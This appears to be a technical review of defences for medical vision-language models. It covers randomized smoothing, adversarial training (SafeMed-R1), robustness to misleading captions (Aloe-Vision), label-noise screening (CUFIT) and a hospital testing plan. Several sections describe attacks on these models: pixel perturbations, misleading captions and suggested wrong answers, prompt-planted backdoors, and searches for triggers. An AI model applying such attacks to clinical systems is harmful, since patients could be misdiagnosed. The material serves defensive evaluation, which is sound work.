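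3. The most common answer becomes the diagnosis.
4. The share of copies that gave this answer determines the certified radius, the size of change that cannot alter it.

If an attacker changes the scan slightly, the noisy copies of the changed scan still largely overlap with those of the original, so the vote can shift only by a limited amount. Let p be the share of votes for the winning answer and Φ the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. After a change of size r, the share is at least Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) − r/σ). It stays above one half, so the answer stays the same, as long as r is smaller than

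$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Suppose σ is 0.5, where 1 is the distance from black to white, and 930 of 1,000 noisy copies of an X-ray are classified as pneumonia. The true share might be a little lower than 93%, so the method uses a cautious lower bound of about 0.90. Since Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.90) is 1.28, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A change of size 0.3 would, at worst, lower the vote for pneumonia to 75%. If all 1,000 copies had agreed, the lower bound would be about 0.993 and the radius 1.23, so a radius above that needs more copies or more noise.

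The radius measures the total change to the image, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, moving every value by 8/255 gives a total of 12.2, or 19 times the certified radius of 0.64 in the example. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.64 is less than half a brightness level per value. The certificate would not cover a visible trigger either, since adding a white square of 16 by 16 pixels to a black background is a change of about 28.

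A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If noisy pre-training caused a model to miss a certain kind of fracture, the model might answer "no fracture" on every noisy copy, and that wrong answer would have a large radius. Certified accuracy is therefore the useful measure. It is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with at least a given radius. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so a hospital that runs the model once per scan to save time doesn't get that guarantee.

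For models that answer questions, an image certificate doesn't cover changes to the question. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that separate certificates for the image and the text can't simply be combined, because an attacker could stay within both limits and still change the answer. They derive a joint certificate and test it on harmful-content filters and tabular data, but not on scans.

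There is also no obvious way to count votes when a model writes reports, because two noisy copies of an image rarely produce exactly the same text. Seferis, Wu and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by sorting the responses into categories and counting how many fall into each. In medicine, the categories could be "mentions a collapsed lung" and "does not", but the certificate would then cover only that finding.

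### PromptSmooth and its successor

Smoothing works only if the model is accurate on very noisy images, which are rare in medical training data. A denoiser can clean the images first, but it requires many pairs of clean and noisy images and a separate training run for each noise level. Diffusion models can also remove noise, but they need large amounts of data to learn what medical images look like.

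*PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) leaves the medical model unchanged and learns a prompt, a few extra tokens added to its text input. The prompt shifts the text features so that they better match the features of noisy images. BAPLe used the same kind of learned prompt to plant a backdoor. One adapted model can handle several noise levels, which saves a good deal of computation. Hussein and colleagues report that the method was effective in tests with three medical models on six datasets covering various types of imaging.

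Adapting only the text prompt has a limited effect, because it doesn't change how the image encoder processes a noisy scan. Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, acknowledge that PromptSmooth struggled at high noise levels. Its successor, PromptSmooth++, also adapts the image encoder, and they report significantly higher certified accuracy than existing methods with little loss of clean accuracy. One version uses a small number of labelled images to learn prompts for both encoders. The other needs no labels and trains small LoRA matrices in the image encoder at test time, using a loss that rewards confident predictions on noisy inputs.

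The version without labels is convenient, but rewarding confidence makes a model more confident in its existing predictions, including the wrong ones. The proof behind the certificate also assumes that the same classifier is applied to the original scan and the attacked one. If the model adapts to each scan, an attack could change the adaptation too, so the certificate would need a further argument to cover this case.

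### SafeMed-R1: attacks on models that explain their answers

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The study started from Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters, and used 88,995 questions about eight types of medical image, holding out a fifth of the questions for testing.

Training has two stages, both using LoRA. In the first, the model learns to reproduce reference answers, and half of the batches contain attacked inputs. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to the same attacked input and a separate reward model scores the reasoning in each. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Pramana and colleagues also trained an "instruct" version, which answers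 without reasoning and goes through only the first stage.

| Model | Clean | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B, not fine-tuned | 68.75 | 54.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, not fine-tuned | 78.00 | 59.50 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, instruct | 95.43 | 26.07 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, reasoning | 94.25 | 25.14 |
| SafeMed-R1, instruct | 92.77 | 82.27 |
| SafeMed-R1, reasoning | 91.47 | 84.45 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 3 points and raised it on attacked images by 56 to 59 points. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have made the model far more vulnerable to attacked images than it was before. If this finding is confirmed, a hospital that fine-tunes only for accuracy on clean images could remove protection that the original model had.

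However, the attacks may not have been equally strong for every model. MedGemma lost only about a fifth of its correct answers here, whereas Shiroshima and Takemoto's attacks with full access succeeded more than 80% of the time. Pramana and colleagues don't state the budget of their test attack. They used only PGD and changed only the images, so these results don't cover AutoAttack or altered questions. The test attacks changed pixels, while the training attacks changed the numerical form in which the model receives its input. Given this difference, the high robust scores would be more impressive if the test attack was strong, but a weak attack would make them easier to explain.

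The reasoning version of SafeMed-R1 scored 2.2 points higher than the instruct version under attack, so Pramana and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps a model resist attacks. But the reasoning version also had an extra stage of training on attacked inputs. With ordinary fine-tuning, which included no attacked inputs, the reasoning version did slightly worse than the instruct version.

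The framework also includes randomized smoothing, but Pramana and colleagues give no certified results and say that computing them still takes a lot of computation for large models. Most hospitals could not run even the training, which took 192 hours for each imaging type on 16 data-centre graphics processors, compared with 144 hours without the attacks.

### Aloe-Vision: protection learned from one kind of X-ray

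An attacker can mislead a model that reads text with simple tricks that require no computation. *Aloe-Vision* (Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) tested four: a wrong caption written on the image, a wrong caption in the question, a suggested wrong answer, and a legend that doesn't match the image. Its models are versions of Qwen2-VL with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 3.57 million medical and general examples.

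They then trained each model for one more pass on 17,200 misleading examples, all made from FracAtlas, a set of X-rays of broken bones. The test images came from eight other medical datasets, including MRI and ultrasound, so the experiment tests whether protection learned on one kind of image carries over to others. The table gives accuracy on questions about the whole image, where guessing would score 41.7%.

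| Misleading cue | 7B, standard | 7B, robust | 72B, standard | 72B, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 66.6 |
| Wrong caption on the image | 2.3 | 13.7 | 3.5 | 16.2 |
| Wrong caption in the question | 15.0 | 43.8 | 8.2 | 51.0 |
| Suggested wrong answer | 41.6 | 50.2 | 75.0 | 63.5 |

Much of the protection carried over. On questions about a marked region, the robust 7B model scored 58.5% with a wrong caption in the question, up from 10.3%. Captions written on the image remained a serious weakness. Even the robust 72B model got only 16.2% right, far below chance, so it still usually followed the caption. Newer and larger models are no safer by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 70.2% to 6.4% under the same attack.

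Guasch-Martí and colleagues write that the robust models consistently did better under attack, but the last row is an exception. The standard 72B model scored higher when someone suggested a wrong answer (75.0%) than when there was no suggestion (63.0%). It may have learned to rule out whatever the user suggests, which leaves fewer options to choose from. Training on misleading examples could encourage the same shortcut, since every suggestion in them is wrong. Mixing in correct suggestions would help test whether the robust models reject those too.

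The experiment is also a limited test of transfer. The test datasets include other X-rays, and the scores combine all the imaging types, so the gain on MRI or ultrasound alone could be smaller. The robust models were also trained on every kind of attack in the test. It is unknown how well they would perform against a new kind, or against a computed change to the pixels.

### What protection costs on ordinary images

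The main objection to adversarial fine-tuning is that it makes a model's features less expressive. A model trained to ignore small pixel changes may lose fine detail that it needs for other tasks. Xing and colleagues found that this happened to CLIP and recommend using adversarial fine-tuning sparingly. They fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, using three adversarial methods (TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE), and then tested it on 16 other datasets without further training. The attack budget was 1/255.

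| Fine-tuning method | TinyImageNet, clean | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 61.5 | 2.7 |
| Ordinary | 77.1 | 55.8 | 2.9 |
| TeCoA | 70.9 | 40.3 | 26.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 66.9 | 42.3 | 28.8 |
| FARE | 73.6 | 51.0 | 20.0 |

Average clean accuracy fell by 21 points with TeCoA, but almost 6 of those points were also lost with ordinary fine-tuning, because a model that specialises in one dataset tends to get worse at others. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, TeCoA lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on the other datasets and 6.2 on TinyImageNet itself. The objection therefore holds for general-purpose use but is weaker for a model that a hospital will use only for the task it was fine-tuned on. FARE, which needs no labels and keeps the new features close to the original ones, reduced clean accuracy much less but also gave less protection.

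This fits the small losses of 1.5 to 4.1 points with DGHFA and SafeMed-R1, whose clean scores all come from in-domain tests. Neither study measured the loss on scans from another hospital, where the CLIP results suggest it could be larger. The only medical dataset among Xing and colleagues' 16 can't show how large the loss would be, because the original CLIP scored 52.0% on its two classes, close to guessing, and had little accuracy to lose. Aloe-Vision's robust training did not consistently lower scores on ten ordinary benchmarks, where changes ranged from −1.8 to +4.3 points, probably because a model can learn to rely less on captions without becoming less sensitive to images.

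A large budget may also be more harmful for medical images than for photographs. If a lung nodule is 12 brightness levels lighter than its surroundings, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can erase it by darkening the nodule by 6 levels and lightening the surroundings by 6. Adversarial training then teaches the model to report a nodule that is no longer visible. None of these studies breaks its results down by how faint the findings were, so a hospital that looks for subtle disease should start with a smaller budget.

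A defence that loses *a* points on clean scans and gains *b* points on attacked ones reduces total errors only when the share of attacked scans is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). That threshold is 6% on tissue and 23% on X-rays for DGHFA, and about 4.5% for SafeMed-R1. Few hospitals will ever see attacks on that scale. The reason to use these defences is therefore to limit the harm an attacker could do with a few chosen scans, as in insurance fraud, rather than to improve average accuracy.

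Xing and colleagues propose a less demanding alternative that changes each incoming image rather than the model, pushing the image's features away from where an attacker may have moved them. This raised average accuracy under attack to 39.2% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 1.8 points. However, Xing and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. In Fime and colleagues' federated experiment, a defence of this type greatly reduced accuracy on attacked CT images, so a hospital should test such a defence on its own model before using it.

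### Models with known upstream noise

None of these defences was tested on models whose pre-training noise the researchers had measured or added. The noise ratios in the pre-training data of CONCH, CXR-CLIP and Qwen3-VL are unknown. Guasch-Martí and colleagues came closest by training one version of their 7B model with low-quality examples and another without them, but they report scores under attack only for the filtered version. Han and colleagues tested RAN on models with known pre-training noise, but not on attacked scans.

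The two problems could offset or worsen each other. Pre-training on altered images, as in Han and colleagues' experiments, may make a model harder to attack. But distillation could worsen the effects of pre-training noise, because DGHFA copies the teacher's answers and gradients and gives most weight to images the teacher is unsure about, where a teacher with noisy pre-training is least reliable. Researchers could test this by applying adversarial training to Han and colleagues' nine models, which range from 0% to 30% noise, and measuring the clean and robust accuracy of each.

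## Fine-tuning with degraded scans and wrong labels (2024–2026)

Hospitals are likely to encounter blurred scans and mistaken labels far more often than attacks. Fine-tuning can help with both. In one study, fine-tuning on a small share of clean images greatly raised BiomedCLIP's accuracy on degraded ones, but mainly by teaching it tasks it could not do before. CUFIT, a method that screens out doubtful labels, handled random label errors very well but did only slightly better than older methods on real ones. It uses the pre-trained features to decide which labels to trust, so noise in the pre-training data could make it less reliable.

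### How much ordinary artefacts lower accuracy

An artefact is a distortion caused by the patient, the scanner or the operator. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, BiomedCLIP and MedGemma. For each of three imaging types, the models had to tell 100 normal images from 100 that showed disease. Software then added random noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation, either weakly enough to leave an image readable or strongly enough to make it unreadable.

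| Imaging type | Accuracy, unaltered | Relative change, weak artefacts | Strong artefacts noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT (cross-sections made with light) | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

The changes are relative, so the fall on chest X-rays is about 6 percentage points, which is still a lot for models that started only 10 points above guessing. The last column is more worrying, because a model that fails to detect unreadable scans will usually give a diagnosis anyway.

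Individual results differed widely from the averages. Weak random noise cut BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 76.0% to 46.6%, while cropping raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on brain MRI by 13.3% in relative terms, to 73.9%. Cheng and colleagues think cropping helped by removing the blank background. With step-by-step prompts on chest X-rays, MedGemma reasoned its way to one answer and then gave another for 20.4% of the original images and 42.7% of those with weak motion.

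MedGemma also did worse on images with real artefacts. Its accuracy on poor but readable photographs of the retina was 41% lower than on good ones, again in relative terms, and its specificity (the share of healthy eyes it classified as healthy) was 77.5% lower. The good and poor photographs were different images, so part of the gap could come from harder cases. MedGemma was the best at detecting unreadable photographs, at 78%.

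Cheng and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the models, so these results describe the problem but not a remedy. The commercial models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

### RobustMedCLIP: fine-tuning on a few clean images

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning on clean images helps models handle degraded ones. Their benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies seven corruptions to five types of medical image: two kinds of random noise, motion blur, zoom blur, changed brightness, changed contrast and pixelation. Each corruption has five severity levels, which gives 175 test sets. They also used MedMNIST-C, an existing benchmark with lower-resolution images.

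The five models were the general-purpose CLIP, MedCLIP, BiomedCLIP, UniMedCLIP and RobustMedCLIP, which Imam and colleagues made by adding LoRA matrices to BiomedCLIP's image encoder. Fine-tuning this model trains about 1% of its parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1%, 3%, 7% or 10% of the clean training images, drawn from all the imaging types. They call this "few-shot", although 10% ranges from about 130 breast images to more than 9,000 OCT scans.

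Their main measure is the mean corruption error, which compares a model's errors with CLIP's:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{CLIP}}_{s,c}}$$

Here E<sub>s,c</sub> is the share of wrong answers under corruption c at severity s, and C is the set of corruptions. CLIP scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. For example, RobustMedCLIP scored 70.1 on blood cells, while BiomedCLIP scored 112.4.

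The next table shows how much the corruption reduced accuracy on MediMeta-C for the version fine-tuned on 10% of the data. The measure doesn't capture this loss.

| Images | BiomedCLIP, clean | BiomedCLIP, corrupted | RobustMedCLIP, clean | RobustMedCLIP, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (8 types) | 8.6 | 8.3 | 80.1 | 42.7 |
| Breast X-rays (2 classes) | 46.9 | 48.6 | 60.7 | 60.6 |
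| Chest X-rays (3 classes) | 37.5 | 38.0 | 60.9 | 50.8 |
| Retinal photographs (2 classes) | 20.9 | 21.0 | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| Retinal OCT (4 classes) | 20.7 | 22.1 | 67.7 | 48.2 |

RobustMedCLIP did better than BiomedCLIP in every row. But BiomedCLIP was near or below chance even on clean images, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. On blood cells, corruption lowered RobustMedCLIP's accuracy by 37 points and BiomedCLIP's by 0.3. A clinic should still prefer the model that gets more scans right, but the comparison can't show that LoRA, or the variety of the training images, made the features resistant to corruption. A linear probe trained on the same clean images would be a fairer baseline, and Imam and colleagues don't include one.

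Two of the five gains may not reflect better image recognition. On the breast images, UniMedCLIP scored 39.57% on clean images and under every corruption, presumably because it always gave the same answer. Always giving the other answer would score 60.43%, and RobustMedCLIP got just one more of the 326 clean images right than that. On the retinal photographs, a constant answer would score 79.06% by the same reasoning, and RobustMedCLIP got two more of the 640 clean images right. On corrupted retinal photographs, it did worse than plain CLIP (71.6% against 78.8%).

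RobustMedCLIP fails more clearly on MedMNIST-C. It graded 12.8% of clean retinal photographs correctly, less than the 20% expected from random guessing among the five grades. On corrupted breast images it scored 65.7%, below BiomedCLIP's 71.7%. Its gains on blood cells, chest X-rays and OCT held up on both benchmarks, although Gaussian noise cut its score on the MedMNIST chest X-rays from 87.0% to 40.8%.

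More clean data didn't reliably help with corrupted images. On blood cells, using 10% of the training set instead of 7% raised clean accuracy from 73.3% to 80.1% but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 44.8% to 42.7%. A ResNet version failed altogether, with 16.7% accuracy on clean blood cells. Imam and colleagues interpret this as evidence that transformers are more robust. However, the ResNet version started from MedCLIP and the transformer version from BiomedCLIP, so the difference could equally come from pre-training.

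### CUFIT: choosing which labels to trust

A hospital's own labels can be wrong too, and a model memorises the mistakes more easily when more of its weights are trained. *Curriculum Fine-tuning of Vision Foundation Model for Medical Image Classification* (Yu, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduces CUFIT, which is based on the observation that a linear probe resists this. On a set of about 10,000 skin lesion images with seven diagnoses, the probe took 384 features as input, so it had fewer than 2,700 parameters, too few to memorise thousands of random label errors. A linear probe also can't adapt the features to medical images, which an adapter (a small set of trainable weights inside a fixed encoder, such as LoRA) can do.

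CUFIT combines the two in a curriculum:

1. A linear probe trains on every image, with whatever label it has.
2. A first adapter trains only on images where the probe's prediction matches the label.
3. A second adapter trains only on images where the first adapter's prediction matches the label.
4. The finished system uses the second adapter alone.

All three parts train at the same time, on the same batches. If q<sub>i</sub> is the probe's prediction for image i and y<sub>i</sub> is the label, the first adapter minimises

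$$\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[q_i = y_i]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(p_{\text{adapter}}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Unlike the older methods that Yu and colleagues compared it with, CUFIT doesn't need an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

Suppose 40 of 100 skin images have random wrong labels, and a probe classifies about 75% of images correctly, whatever their labels. Its predictions match 45 of the 60 correct labels. They match a wrong label only when the probe is wrong and its prediction is the same one of six wrong diagnoses, which happens for about 2 of the 40. The first adapter therefore trains on 47 images, and about 96% of their labels are correct. Because that adapter becomes more accurate than the probe, it passes more correct labels on to the second adapter.

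In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues used DINOv2, an image-only model, and replaced some labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. The strongest competing methods, including CoDis, train two networks that pick reliable examples for each other.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Linear probe | Plain adapter | CoDis | CUFIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 10% | 75.6 | 78.6 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
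| | 20% | 75.3 | 72.1 | 80.1 | 81.5 |
| | 40% | 71.0 | 54.9 | 74.1 | 79.1 |
| | 60% | 61.9 | 37.8 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Blood cells | 10% | 97.2 | 95.9 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| | 20% | 96.7 | 89.0 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| | 40% | 95.8 | 69.3 | 93.5 | 98.3 |
| | 60% | 90.3 | 45.6 | 88.0 | 98.2 |

On skin lesions, the plain adapter beat the probe at 10% noise but fell far behind it at 60%. CUFIT kept the advantages of both. Across four datasets and four noise rates, it came first in 15 of 16 cases. The exception was retinal photographs at 10% noise, where JoCor scored 84.8% and CUFIT scored 84.2%.

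Random errors are an easy case for this kind of screening. Even with 60% wrong labels, 40% of the images of each cell type keep the right label, and each of the seven wrong labels gets less than 9%. Real mistakes cluster on diagnoses that look alike. Yu and colleagues also trained on about 35,000 retinal photographs, with an estimated 30% to 40% of labels wrong according to earlier work, and tested on two other collections. CUFIT scored 64.4% overall, JoCor 63.9%, and the plain adapter 62.3%. The study reports no measure of statistical uncertainty, so the half-point lead over JoCor is weak evidence that CUFIT is better. CUFIT did better when every grade of disease counted equally, scoring 53.9% against 48.5% for Co-teaching, another two-network method.

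A successor from May 2026, *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models*, is aimed at hospitals that can train only a small network on fixed features. Many older methods assume that images with a small training loss probably have correct labels. That assumption was unreliable with fixed features, where the losses of correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%, compared with 20% to 30% when an adapter was trained. The proposed method keeps CUFIT's chain of modules and selects images by agreement. CUFIT already selects images this way, although the paper describes it as ranking them by loss, so the new part is using the chain without an adapter.

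### When the features are wrong as well

CUFIT assumes that the pre-trained features separate the diagnoses well enough for a simple probe to catch wrong labels. Noise in the pre-training data can make that assumption false, especially when the encoder has learned to confuse the same diagnoses as the annotators. In the skin example, suppose that whenever the probe misclassifies a wrongly labelled image, it predicts the annotator's wrong diagnosis. It then accepts 10 of the 40 wrong labels instead of 2, and the share of correct labels in the accepted set falls from 96% to 82%. The later adapters would learn the shared mistake from these accepted examples.

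This could easily happen if a vision-language model generated the labels. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which a single frozen model labels the images and there is no second source to compare against. If a hospital then screened those labels with a probe on the same encoder, the probe would tend to agree with the labels even where the encoder was wrong.

Yu and colleagues' results provide little evidence about this risk, because DINOv2 learned from images without captions. They repeated the experiment with BiomedCLIP, on skin lesions and retinal photographs with 40% wrong labels, and CUFIT again beat both the probe and the plain adapters. But the noise ratio of BiomedCLIP's pre-training data is unknown, and they had no cleaner version of the model to compare it with.

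None of these medical studies varied both kinds of noise together. Chen and colleagues did so on small photographs and report much the same pattern as with correct task labels. The nearest medical evidence comes from outlining organs on scans. *Good Enough?* (2025) pre-trained models on outlines of differing quality, then fine-tuned them on clean ones. Models pre-trained on rough outlines, drawn by the software MedSAM, performed about as well as those pre-trained on much better ones, and both beat models without pre-training.

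That result is encouraging, but it probably doesn't carry over to captions, because a ragged outline still marks roughly the right organ, while a swapped caption can name the wrong disease. The fine-tuning labels were also clean, so the experiment doesn't test the case CUFIT addresses, where some of those labels are wrong.

### How much credit medical training deserves

McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, compared two medical models, MedGemma and LLaVA-Med, with their general counterparts, Gemma 3 and LLaVA. They call the medical models "fine-tuned", but the models' developers did this training and it was broad, so a hospital would count it as part of pre-training. Each of the four tasks had 50 images with the disease and 50 without. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models had to answer in one word, averaged over six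 ways of asking.

| Task | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 60 | 79 | 69 | 58 |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 45 | 70 | 56 | 50 |
| Melanoma, skin image | 32 | 58 | 50 | 49 |
| Breast cancer, tissue slide | 41 | 51 | 51 | 51 |

Part of MedGemma's lead over Gemma in the first three rows comes from Gemma's refusals, which count as wrong here. Gemma refused 6%, 24% and 37% of these questions, while MedGemma refused almost none. Among the questions it answered, Gemma was right 63%, 59% and 50% of the time, which cuts MedGemma's lead to about 16, 11 and 8 points. On tissue slides, MedGemma had no lead left. This roughly supports McLaughlin and colleagues' conclusion that the gains are limited to simpler tasks, though I would say the gains shrink as tasks get harder.

 

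LLaVA-Med gained nothing on any task, and on brain tumours it scored 11 points below LLaVA.

The wording of the question affected the results as much as the training did. MedGemma's accuracy on pneumonia rose from 56% to 75% when the option "No Pneumonia" came first instead of second. Without the instruction to answer in one word, its average accuracy over all four tasks fell from 68% to 36%, mostly because it refused to answer more often. LLaVA-Med's answers on pneumonia depended on the wording and not on the X-ray. Its accuracy was exactly 50% with all six wordings. Its F1 score was 0 with two of them, which is what a model gets by always answering "no", and 67 with the other four, which is what it gets by always answering "yes".

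McLaughlin and colleagues also had each model describe the image freely, then asked GPT-5.1 to make a diagnosis from the description alone. This raised MedGemma's F1 score on pneumonia from 59 to 64 but barely changed its score on brain tumours, so the way the questions were asked explains only some of the errors.

Changing the order of two options shifted results by 19 points, more than most of the gains credited to robust fine-tuning. RobustMedCLIP's comparisons are especially vulnerable to this problem because its rivals classified images by matching them to short texts, without any training on the task. BiomedCLIP's 20.9% on retinal photographs might have been close to 79% if a different text had led it to favour the other answer. Part of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore have come from correcting a poor match between the prompt and the model. CUFIT's comparisons are less vulnerable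 because every method trained a classifier on the same images and none depended on a prompt.

Even a real gain from medical training may not mean that a model reads images better. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, asked models simple questions about 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants, such as a hand with six fingers. MedGemma 4B scored 69.9% on typical anatomy, compared with 43.9% for Gemma 3 4B, but only 33.0% on the rare variants, compared with 37.0% for Gemma. Medical training seems to have taught the model what bodies usually look like. That knowledge can raise its score on blurred scans of typical anatomy without making it better at detecting unusual anatomy.

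## Choosing and testing a defence in a hospital (2026)

Suppose a hospital wants a model that can tell whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. It has 5,000 labelled X-rays, each from a different patient, and plans to adapt a vision-language model whose pre-training data it can't see. It sets aside 3,500 X-rays for training, 500 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final test. Most defences take little compute to train on a set this small, but checking labels takes more staff time. A gain of one or two points is also hard to confirm with so few cases.

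### What each level of access allows

The choice of defence depends first on what the hospital can get from the supplier. The table uses round numbers: 20 passes through the training images, 200 training steps a second on one graphics processor (one image per step), and one minute of a radiologist's time per X-ray.

| Access | Defences available | Computing | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | MLP tuning, RAN, label screening on fixed features, randomized smoothing | Minutes for training; smoothing needs about 1,000 encoder runs per scan | 8 hours to re-read 500 labels |
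| Weights | The above, plus LoRA on clean images, CUFIT, adversarial training, PromptSmooth | 6 minutes for LoRA, about twice that for CUFIT, about an hour for adversarial training | The same, plus a specialist who can train and attack neural networks |
| Weights and clean image-report pairs | The above, plus backdoor removal with CleanCLIP or PAR | At least 21 minutes for each pass through 250,000 pairs | The same, plus 5 hours to check a sample of 300 pairs |

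If the hospital receives only the encoder's features, RAN takes almost no extra work to try once MLP tuning is in place. Smoothing is much more expensive. If the supplier charges per image, sending 1,000 noisy copies of each scan multiplies the bill by 1,000, and the hospital also has to train its classifier on noisy scans. An online supplier could change the encoder without notice, so the hospital should store the features of about 100 scans and check regularly that the service still returns the same features for them.

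Re-reading 500 labels shows whether label screening is worthwhile. If 50 are wrong, the error rate is 10%, give or take 2.6 points. At that rate, CUFIT did better than plain fine-tuning in tests with random errors, though its lead on real errors was small.

A hospital with access to the model's weights can use adversarial training. With ten-step attacks, each training step takes about 11 times as much computation, which is manageable for a small classifier. But training SafeMed-R1, which writes out its reasoning, took over 3,000 processor-hours for each imaging type. For most hospitals, fine-tuning with LoRA on clean, varied scans is a better first step, because blurred images are a daily problem, unlike attacks.

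Backdoor removal requires far more data than this hospital has. Even if all 5,000 X-rays came with reports, they would be only 2% as many as the 250,000 clean pairs assumed in the tests of PAR. A public collection could fill the gap, but the hospital can't verify by sampling that it is clean. If 250 of the 250,000 pairs were poisoned, a random sample of 300 would include a poisoned one only 26% of the time, and a reviewer might not recognise it. A hospital with a specific reason to suspect a model would usually do better to choose another one.

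### A test plan that keeps the dangers apart

Each test should change one thing and leave the classifier unchanged. The hospital should also report each score separately, since a good average could hide a complete failure on attacked scans.

1. Train a linear probe and test it on the 1,000 held-out X-rays. This is the baseline for every defence. RAN also needs a comparison with plain MLP tuning.
2. Run the same classifiers on X-rays from an outside hospital, without retraining them or moving the threshold for a positive result.
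3. Make degraded copies of the held-out X-rays, with one fault at a time (motion, noise, poor contrast or cropping) at several strengths. Add real scans that radiographers rejected, to see whether the system gives a diagnosis for an unreadable image.
4. Attack about 200 of the held-out X-rays at several budgets, for example 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255.
5. Add possible triggers to scans that show pneumonia and count how often the answer changes to "no pneumonia".

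A partner hospital's unpublished scans are the best choice for the second test. A public collection may have been part of the model's pre-training data, and the hospital can't check this if the supplier keeps that data secret. Two radiologists should label the outside scans by the same rules used for the hospital's own scans, because otherwise a difference in labelling could look like a failure of the model.

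None of these tests measures the harm from pre-training noise. That would require an otherwise identical encoder with cleaner pre-training, which the hospital doesn't have. A second encoder from another developer is a partial substitute. If probes on the two encoders give different results for a group of scans, a radiologist can check whether those scans share a feature, such as a chest drain. This may expose a mistake that one encoder has learned, but it won't show whether wrong captions caused it.

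The attack in the fourth test has to target the whole system, including any added MLP or image-cleaning step. A hospital that has only the model's features can't compute such an attack directly. It can use attacks computed on a public model, but a system that withstands those may still fail against someone who has the weights. A hospital with the weights should also check that its attack is strong enough. An undefended classifier should get almost everything wrong when the attack budget is large, and adding attack steps should never make the attack less successful.

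The trigger search needs few scans but has to try many triggers. A mark that works 90% of the time should change about 18 of 20 answers, so 20 scans are enough to spot it easily. But a 16-by-16 white square fits into a 224-by-224 image in 43,681 positions. Trying them all on 20 scans takes about 874,000 encoder runs, or 24 minutes at 600 runs a second, and that covers only one size, shape and colour. The hospital should start with marks that could pass unnoticed, such as side markers, lettering and small patches in the corners. It should also try each mark on a classifier built on another encoder, since a mark that covers the pneumonia could change the answer even without a backdoor. Finding a trigger is good evidence of a backdoor, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

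### How many cases a small gain needs

For a model with accuracy p, the number of independent cases needed for a 95% margin of error of ±m is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

With p at 0.80 and m at 0.01, n is about 6,100. The hospital doesn't have that many X-rays in total, and its 1,000 test cases give a margin of ±2.5 points. Repeated scans of one patient help less than scans of new patients. With three scans per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the hospital would need about 12,300 scans from 4,100 patients.

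Comparing two models on separate groups of patients is harder still, because chance affects both scores. For a margin of ±1 point on the difference, each group would need about 12,300 cases. Testing both models on the same cases removes much of this uncertainty, because only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up a share q of all cases, and the two models are about equally accurate, the number needed is roughly

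$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,q}{m^2}$$

| Cases that only one model gets right | Cases needed for ±1 point |
|---|---|
| 2% | 770 |
| 5% | 1,900 |
| 10% | 3,800 |
| 32% | 12,300 |

The last row shows what would happen if two models with 80% accuracy made their mistakes independently. Sharing cases would then save nothing per model. Two classifiers on the same encoder usually make many of the same mistakes, so q should be much lower.

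If RAN alone is right on 35 of the 1,000 test X-rays and MLP tuning alone is right on 15, RAN leads by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of ±1.4 points, so the gain is probably real. If the split is 30 to 20, the lead is 1 point with the same margin, and chance could explain it. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true gain of 1 point when exactly one method is right on 5% of cases (q = 5%), the hospital would need about 3,900 test cases.

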